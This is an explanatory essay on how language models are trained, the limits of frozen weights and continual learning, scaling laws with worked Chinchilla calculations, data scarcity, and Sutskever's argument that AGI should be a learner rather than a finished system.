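# Scaling pretraining and continual learning as routes to general AI

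## How language models are trained, and where their learning stops

Large language models are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. From about 2020, developers made them better at almost everything, mainly by training bigger models on more text with more computing power. Many people thought this approach would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. People disagree about whether such a system should already know how to do every job when it is released, or should be able to learn any job afterwards, as a new employee does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, argued for the second view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Much of the disagreement arises because the weights of present models, the numbers that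 hold what they have learned, normally stop changing once the developer releases them.

### One model from start to release

Most developers keep the details of training private. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, including the data, the code and the intermediate versions, so readers can follow one model's training from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights. The model is small compared with the leading commercial systems, but its training stages follow much the same order.

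The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. Take the sentence "The invoice is due on Friday" and treat each word as one token. Given "The invoice is due on", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If "Friday" gets a probability of one quarter, the penalty is the negative logarithm of that number, about 1.39. A probability of one half would have cost 0.69, and certainty would have cost nothing. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties over the whole text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, write it as

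$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, *w<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and *P* is the probability the model gave that token after seeing all the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training program works out for every weight which small change would lower the loss, and makes it. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is itself the answer. And since almost any regularity in the text helps with the guessing, whether it is grammar, a fact about Mongolia or the usual layout of an invoice, the weights come to hold a great deal of all three.

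The developers trained Olmo 3's larger model on about 5.5 trillion tokens in this way. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and another 100 billion that included many long documents, so that it could handle up to 65,000 tokens at once. All three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics chips.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text and not much else. Chen and colleagues point out that it cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation, and it might well respond to a question about invoices with three more questions about invoices. Post-training, which took roughly nine days for Olmo 3, turns the model into an assistant. First, people or other models supply requests with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The next step uses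 pairs of answers, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The last step is reinforcement learning, which scores the results of the model's actions and makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. For a mathematics problem, the model writes out several attempts, a program checks their final answers, and training shifts the weights toward whatever the successful attempts had in common.

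That last step is slow. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the resources used in each stage of training Olmo 3. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and producing them took 87% of the energy used in the final stages of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and 5 to 6 on complex reasoning, compared with the stage before it. Pretraining still used far more computing power, with about 1.12 million chip-hours for the shared base, compared with about 97,000 for the preference and reinforcement stages of the reasoning model. The balance may be different at the largest companies. Sutskever told Patel that they now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though his only source was what people say on Twitter.

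Then the developer tests the model and releases it, and the learning stops. A model whose weights no longer change in use is called a frozen model. Its knowledge ends at a cutoff date, which is June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* of September 1, 2026. Older models are further out of date. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 3 has training data up to August 2023. Using a model does not change its cutoff, and neither does praising or correcting it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights stay the same when a user tells a model it did a good job.

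Besides the difficulty of continual learning, developers have other reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after training. Every benchmark result, safety review and outside sign-off applies to one specific set of weights, and *In-Cell Learning* argues that losing this certification is a bigger drawback of an update than the computing time. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, one of the company's architects, similarly says that people trust a system that works today as it did yesterday, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

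### Four places to put something new

Suppose that on Monday an accountant tells an AI assistant that the firm's invoices put the purchase-order number in the top line and spell out the month in dates. The system could store this in four places, and how much of this would still be there on Tuesday depends a good deal on the place.

The easiest is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The accountant's message now precedes every token the model writes, so it shifts the probabilities of those tokens, and the invoices come out right for the rest of that conversation. This is in-context learning, which means improving at a task by using what is in the context window, with no change to the weights. When the accountant opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the model no longer has the rule. In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measure this loss as the context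 gap, the model's performance with the information in context minus its performance without it.

The accountant could keep Monday's conversation open all week. Some models accept one or two million tokens, according to Transformer, and an invoice rule takes up perhaps thirty. But the rest of the week's conversation takes up room too, and the computation needed to process it grows with its length. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to look for alternatives. Performance can also drop sharply as the text gets longer, even well within the official limit. The usual remedy is to have the model summarize the older material, but the summary may leave out the line about purchase-order numbers.

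Stored notes get around the limit. The software surrounding the model saves the rule in a file or database and puts it back into the context window when it seems relevant. Claude's memory of its users works this way, as a separate store that the model can consult. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides what has to go right into preservation, access, utilization and effect. For the rule to help on Tuesday, the note must still exist, the search must find it, the model must use it, and the invoice must be better as a result. The search may miss the note if Tuesday's request is worded differently, for example as "billing the client", and the rule is then effectively forgotten even though it is still stored.

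A store of written rules can improve a frozen model's performance. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from The Memory Company, gave two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, a store of plain-language rules distilled from earlier successes, failures and corrections. With an empty store, the models did about as well as they did without one. Their success rates rose as the store filled, while those of the same models without a store stayed flat.

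A third possibility is a later, retrained version of the model, but this is the least likely to help by Tuesday. Most providers release a new model only every few months, according to Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Even then, the firm's rule would be in the training data only if the developer included that conversation, and it would make up a few dozen tokens among trillions.

Cursor retrains its own coding model, Composer, much faster, in cycles of about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into scores, and adjusts all the weights. The company then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become notably worse. In comparisons with live users, code edits by the updated model were 2.28% more likely to stay in place,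 and users' dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. An assistant built this way could easily have different weights on Tuesday than on Monday. It probably still wouldn't know about the purchase-order number, because the updates follow what pleases users in general. The company says it is exploring versions tailored to particular organizations, which would come closer to learning such details.

The remaining place for new information is the model's own weights, changed during use. Zhang and colleagues built a research method for this. Their system has the model write questions that the new information would help answer, then answer them with the information in view. It then trains a small set of added weights until the model gives much the same answers without seeing the information. For the accountant, this training could run overnight. The researchers measure how much of the context gap, the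 difference in performance with and without the information in view, the training recovers. If the assistant got 20 invoices in 100 right without the instruction and 90 with it, recovering the full gap would mean getting 90 right on Tuesday without a note or reminder. After fifty successive factual updates, a model with 14 billion weights recovered 88.9% of the gap, which in this example would be about 82 invoices right, and kept 99.8% of its original performance on other tasks.

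Fifty facts is a small number compared with what a person learns over a working life. If the accountant had made a mistake on Monday, it would also be considerably harder to undo in weights than in a note, which can be corrected or deleted, because a rule spread across weights has no single location. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists lasting memory at scale, without full retraining, among the central open problems. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, an undated blog post, says nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. Cursor's five-hour cycle comes close enough that the boundary is unclear, though Cursor works in batches and tests each version before release.

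Changes to a model's weights also don't always last. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them itself and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the changes didn't carry over.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The same weights serve many tasks, and ordinary training changes them to suit the new task without preserving performance on the old ones.

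### Three abilities that debaters run together

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from a stream of experience without losing what was learned before. In the formal version that Chen and colleagues give, a learner meets a series of tasks one after another and tries to keep the total loss over all of them low:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x),y\right)\right]$$

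Here *θ* is the weights, *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the model they define, and *D<sub>k</sub>* is the data for task *k*, which consists of inputs *x* and correct outputs *y*. A developer who had all the data could minimize the same sum by training on everything at once. The problem is continual because the tasks come in sequence and the learner usually can't go back to the old data freely.

Whether stored notes count as continual learning depends partly on the definition, which is disputed. Transformer counts only updates to a model's weights as learning, so by its definition an assistant that keeps perfect notes has learned nothing. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes giving the same tasks to one copy of an agent with its accumulated memory and another with its memory wiped, and counting any lasting advantage as learning. This behavioral test seems more useful, since the accountant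 cares about the invoices and not about where the rule is stored. It leaves open whether notes can capture a skill that takes months to acquire as well as they capture a rule about dates.

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. An assistant that gets an invoice format right after one instruction is more sample-efficient than one that needs five thousand sample invoices. Generalization means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. An assistant trained only on invoices has generalized if it correctly lays out a credit note, or an invoice in a currency that was not in its training data.

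A system can have some of these properties without the others. A frozen model that follows the accountant's rule after a single message is very sample-efficient, at least for rules of that kind, but it retains nothing of the rule by Tuesday. A database retains everything stored in it but does not generalize. Pretraining produces weights that hold an enormous amount of information, much of which the model can apply to new requests, but Olmo 3 needed trillions of tokens to reach that point.

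Sample efficiency and continual learning affect each other. Earlier tasks can make later ones easier to learn, which researchers call forward transfer, and a learner with a lot of it will need fewer examples over time. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel treated generalization as the central issue and asked why models need so much more data than people, and why, even leaving the amount of data aside, it is so much harder to teach a model what one wants. Patel called the second question "more like continual learning" and suggested that the two might be related. They might be, but a model could get much better at either sample efficiency or continual learning without getting better at the other. For example, a model that learned an invoice format from one example instead of a thousand might still not retain it.

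## The case that scaling pretraining produces general ability

Supporters of scaling accept that models need far more text than people do, because the same method improves every skill at once. They argue that a program that has to predict all kinds of text must pick up all kinds of abilities, and that a bigger program with more text picks up more of them. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when the company used this idea to build GPT-3 and GPT-4. In his 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he explained its appeal by saying that with more pretraining, "the model gets better at everything, more or less uniformly", though by then he was arguing against relying on it. His successor, Jakub Pachocki, still holds a version of the view. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the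 intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

### Why predicting text could require understanding it

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) makes the argument by following a model's loss as it falls during training. Branwen measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the loss from guessing a fair coin flip. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Associations between words, such as "Washington" turning up near "Jefferson", take it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to mean something. Each further tenth of a bit takes more training than the last. People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits.

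By that stage the model has already made the easy gains. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how names relate to pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she" with even odds, which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character. An error like having a dead character speak ten sentences after her death adds far less still. So a model can come close to the human score while it still lacks much of what people would call understanding, and it can close the remaining gap only by learning what it lacks.

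A language model can't reliably predict the total on an invoice from memory alone. There are 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, and no collection of text contains more than a small fraction of them. A small network with little data may do best by memorizing the sums it has seen. Branwen argues that with enough varied examples, a general procedure for addition becomes a simpler way to predict the answers than a huge table of memorized sums, so training eventually arrives at the procedure.

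Sutskever extended the argument to people in a 2023 interview with Patel. He said that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. People's writing comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to work these out. Patel objected that a system that learns to imitate people might only match them. Sutskever replied that one could ask the model what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person existed, the model could extrapolate from the ordinary people it had learned to predict. He thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree" but not indefinitely. He still considered it quite likely that AGI would not take exactly this form.

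A perfect predictor would need to understand a great deal, but that doesn't guarantee that training will get anywhere near one. Branwen raises the same doubt, pointing out that computer scientists know several methods that would in theory solve every problem, given a computer bigger than the universe. The internet might hold too little text to teach subtle things, or a network might learn only surface facts and never learn to reason. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and Branwen came to accept the scaling view because of empirical results.

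### What the scaling laws predict

The first of these was a regularity in the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that the loss fell smoothly, following a power law, as they increased the number of weights, the amount of text or the computing power. In a power law, every tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same percentage, which was roughly 10% for computing power.

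OpenAI then tested whether the curve would hold for a much larger model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss was close to the trend. Measured in the same unit, the loss fell by a quarter from GPT-2 to GPT-3, from about 2.3 to 1.73. Branwen wrote that it had halved, but that comparison mixes bits and natural logarithms. GPT-3 could also learn in context from a few examples, which nobody had trained it to do. Many researchers were still unimpressed, and Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus at first was "A Disappointing Paper".

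Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L* is the loss per token in natural logarithms, the unit used for the invoice example in the previous section. The fitted constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. The first term is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data.

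Chinchilla, the model the team built to test the formula, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,868, so the second term is 406.4 / 4,868, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,517, so the third term is 410.7 / 2,517, or 0.163. Adding both terms to the floor gives a loss of about 1.94.

Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes a hundred times the computing power, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The total rises from about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The two penalties shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises only from 14.4% to 16.3%. But the step removes half of the loss that scale could still remove, and Branwen argues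 that the most valuable abilities are in the last part of the loss, though Sutskever doubted in 2025 that a hundredfold increase would transform AI. Another hundredfold increase would bring the loss to 1.75.

The formula also changed how developers divide computing power between model size and training text. Following the 2020 results, a developer with ten times more computing power would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Chinchilla took about as much computing power to train as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

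The exact constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, reconstructed the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their own fit gives *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. With these values, the same worked example gives the following result.

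| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is slightly below the refitted floor, which no model should be able to reach. In both versions, scaling helps and the gains shrink, but the versions differ in how much is left to gain. That difference is important if the last part of the loss matters most.

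Even a formula that predicted the loss perfectly would not predict which tasks improve. The loss is an average over every token, and the total on an invoice is perhaps one token in a hundred, so two models could have the same loss even if only one of them can add. Brown and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got two-digit sums right about half the time, while the full model got essentially all of them right, a jump that could not have been predicted from the smooth loss curve.

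Part of the jump comes from the scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) points out that many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right 33% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 77%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks sudden on the test. This helps explain some jumps after the fact, but a developer who knows only the loss still can't work out the per-digit accuracy.

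When asked in 2020 what a model with a lower loss than GPT-3's would be able to do, Branwen answered "I don't know", and OpenAI's answer in 2026 is similar. On a test set of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. These figures can't be compared with DeepMind's because code is more predictable than prose. OpenAI began getting solutions to open mathematics problems after it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki expects more such abilities at losses between 0.7 and 0.68. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

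### Whether everything improves together

If pretraining raises general ability, models that do well on one test should do well on most others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) checked this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They gathered the scores of 77 publicly available pretrained models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and looked for the fewest underlying factors that would reproduce the scores. One factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%. Within each family, the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The models had not been post-trained, so the result bears directly on pretraining.

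The research organization Epoch AI puts a similar idea to practical use. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score by item response theory, a method from educational testing that *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. Each model gets a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score depends on the gap between them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - d)}}$$

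where *C* is the model's capability, *d* is the test's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores on it rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The method can place two models on one scale even if they have taken few tests in common. It can't be used to show that general ability exists, however, because it assumes a single scale from the start. The work of Ruan and colleagues is better evidence, as they let the number of factors come out of the data.

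A strong common factor is weaker evidence of uniform improvement than it seems. Suppose each larger model in a series gains 20 points on a law exam and 2 points on a planning test. The two scores would be perfectly correlated, and one factor would explain both, even though the law score was rising ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) likewise found one dominant factor among commercial models. It considered two explanations, that skills generalize or that companies work on improving all the scores at once, and the scores are consistent with both. The second factor separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models then were, from models with the opposite profile.

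Larger models have even done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and ended up with 11, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word from the usual one. Larger models did worse because they had memorized the original better. But when Wei, Kim and colleagues tested models trained with more computing power, in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), performance fell and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks and kept falling on only four.

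Rare knowledge is a more serious exception. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Larger models did better on the rare facts, but at the measured rate of improvement, they would have had to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer those questions well. Some knowledge, such as an accountant's house rules for invoices, appears in no pretraining documents.

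A model can also recall a fact better in one direction than the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79% of the time. When given the parents' names and asked for the celebrity child, it was right 33% of the time. The facts were the same, but people write that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer far more often than they write that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. So more pretraining seems to improve almost everything, but how much depends heavily on what people have written down and how often.

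### When the text runs out

A second objection is that the supply of text is limited. In 2023 Sutskever told Patel that the data situation was still quite good but that the data would run out one day, and by 2025 this was one of his reasons for thinking the age of scaling was over. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. In the worked example, the first hundredfold increase in computing power needs 14 trillion tokens, the second needs 140 trillion, and the third would need 1,400 trillion, several times the estimated stock.

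Hoffmann's formula limits how far a developer can lower the loss by enlarging the model without adding text. With the data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the third term stays at 0.163 however large the model becomes, so the loss can't go below 1.85.

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with varying amounts of repetition. Up to four passes through the data were almost as good as fresh text. Each further pass helped less, and passes beyond about the 16th added little. By their fitted curve, even endless repetition is worth only about 16 times the original data. In the worked example, that would cover slightly more than one further tenfold increase.

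Developers can also have models write new training text. This practice has a bad reputation because of *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), in which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained each generation of models on the output of the last. The models first lost rare content and later produced nonsense. But the researchers had largely replaced the human text with generated text, which a developer has no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues added the generated text to the original data, and the models did not collapse.

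Training a model on rewordings of a text seems to work better than repeating the original. The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared the two in *Kimi K2* (2025). A model trained ten times on the same factual text answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while a model trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9% correctly. Rewording helps the model learn facts already in the text, but it doesn't add new ones. Generated data can probably go further in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

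*Pre-Training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how to train a model when text is limited but computing power is not. The researchers trained models on 200 million tokens. With standard settings, making more passes over the text or adding more weights helped at first, then made the models worse because they began to memorize the text. Much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorization by pulling the weights toward zero, fixed this. The best setting was 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that, with unlimited computing power, the combined method would reach a loss that the standard method would need about five times as much data to match. They then trained a single model, an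 eighth of the size of the group, to copy the group's predictions, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

This reply is partly convincing, because computing power can replace some of the missing text, so the third term of Hoffmann's formula isn't fixed. But the experiments were very small, and none trained a model close to the size of a commercial one. Projections suggest that the advantage would persist with more data. Even with a fivefold saving, though, models would still need vastly more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

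The limited supply of text had not stopped progress in pretraining by late 2026. In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The measurement is open to some doubt because the test set was small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens partway through the series, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

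### How much of recent progress came from scale

OpenAI's figures show pretraining improving over time, but not necessarily with scale. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as evidence against a plateau but wanted the same graph plotted against computing power instead of dates. OpenAI credits the recent fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, according to Free Press Journal, but the published curve doesn't separate their effects.

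The earlier, flat part of the curve is harder to explain under the scaling view. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of working before they answer.

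Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point with numbers from several models. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he explains that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but takes no account of reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures he gave for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

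| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Something other than better pretraining must explain the difference, probably reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher. Better pretraining therefore probably helped, but reinforcement learning helped more over this period. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every step is the same size, so we can't conclude from these scores that reinforcement learning helped exactly twice as much.

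Other evidence fits this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became prominent. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also from Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. More directly, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that reinforcement learning alone raised a pretrained model's score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

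Defenders of pretraining can reply, with Pachocki, that reinforcement learning draws out abilities that were already there. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at each problem, but the plain pretrained models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts, which suggests that the pretrained models could already find the solutions but rarely did. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning for much longer, and their model solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts. The reply therefore fits the short training runs of 2025, but it fits less well as companies put more computing power into reinforcement learning, which by Sutskever's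 secondhand account already used more computing power than pretraining.

Scale still matters after the shift, since reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of computing power. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure how reinforcement learning's results grow with computing power. The results followed an S-shaped curve that leveled off at a ceiling, which depended on the method. But reinforcement learning lacks pretraining's breadth. Sutskever told Patel that nobody had to choose the data for pretraining because the answer was to use everything, while reinforcement learning requires developers to decide which tasks to build. If abilities improve because companies built training tasks for them one by one, scale may still be a cause, but the generality comes partly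 from the developers.

Kaplan goes further in his statement, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That is less than twice the larger run in the worked example, which was only a scaled-up model from 2022. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper with Kaplan and co-founded Anthropic, also attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

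"Algorithms" in such statements can include better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of data from that of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of text, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, which means that efficiency nearly doubled every year. This only partly supports the scaling view, because much of the improvement came from choosing text carefully, while the original idea was that the choice of text hardly mattered. Patel and Han suspect that it matters less for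 large models, which have room for nearly everything.

They also think that the factor of 3.7 understates the value of work on model design, which mainly helped by making very large training runs possible without breakdowns. That makes it difficult to give scale and algorithms separate shares of the credit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had put the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times. When the researchers removed known innovations from small models one at a time, and added estimates for the ones they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from the change to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older kind of network grows with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026),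 in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that saves 10% or so in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient, so a company that never ran large models would hardly notice its value.

The effects of more compute and better algorithms are easier to tell apart over short periods. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason, and that its best guess was that AI was helping with the research. This is strong evidence that scale is not the only source of progress, at least at Anthropic. Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps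 the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

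## Sutskever's argument that pretraining and AGI overshot the target

Sutskever accepts most of the case for scaling. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that three days after his November 25, 2025 interview with Patel, he wrote on X that current methods would keep improving models without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. He disagrees about what developers should be trying to build.

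### The argument in five steps

The argument took less than five minutes of the interview, and Sutskever left some of the connections unstated. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The term "AGI" arose as a reaction to "narrow AI". A chess program could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else, so people wanted a program that could do everything.
2. Pretraining made models better at everything at once, so it seemed to be the way to get such a program.
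3. By that standard a human being is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge.
4. People instead have a foundation of skills and rely on continual learning for the rest.
5. So the thing to build is a learner. Sutskever imagines "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who doesn't know much yet and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor.

Patel restated the conclusion as the view that a superintelligence is a mind that can learn to do every job in the economy, even if it doesn't know how to do any of them when it is released. Sutskever agreed and expected its deployment to include a period of trial and error.

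### How well the steps hold up

Sutskever's account of the origin of the term "AGI" is partly right. The earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about future arms races. Gubrud worried about machines that could replace people in running a factory, flying an airplane or planning a battle. His definition of AGI required systems that can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", so the term included learning from the start.

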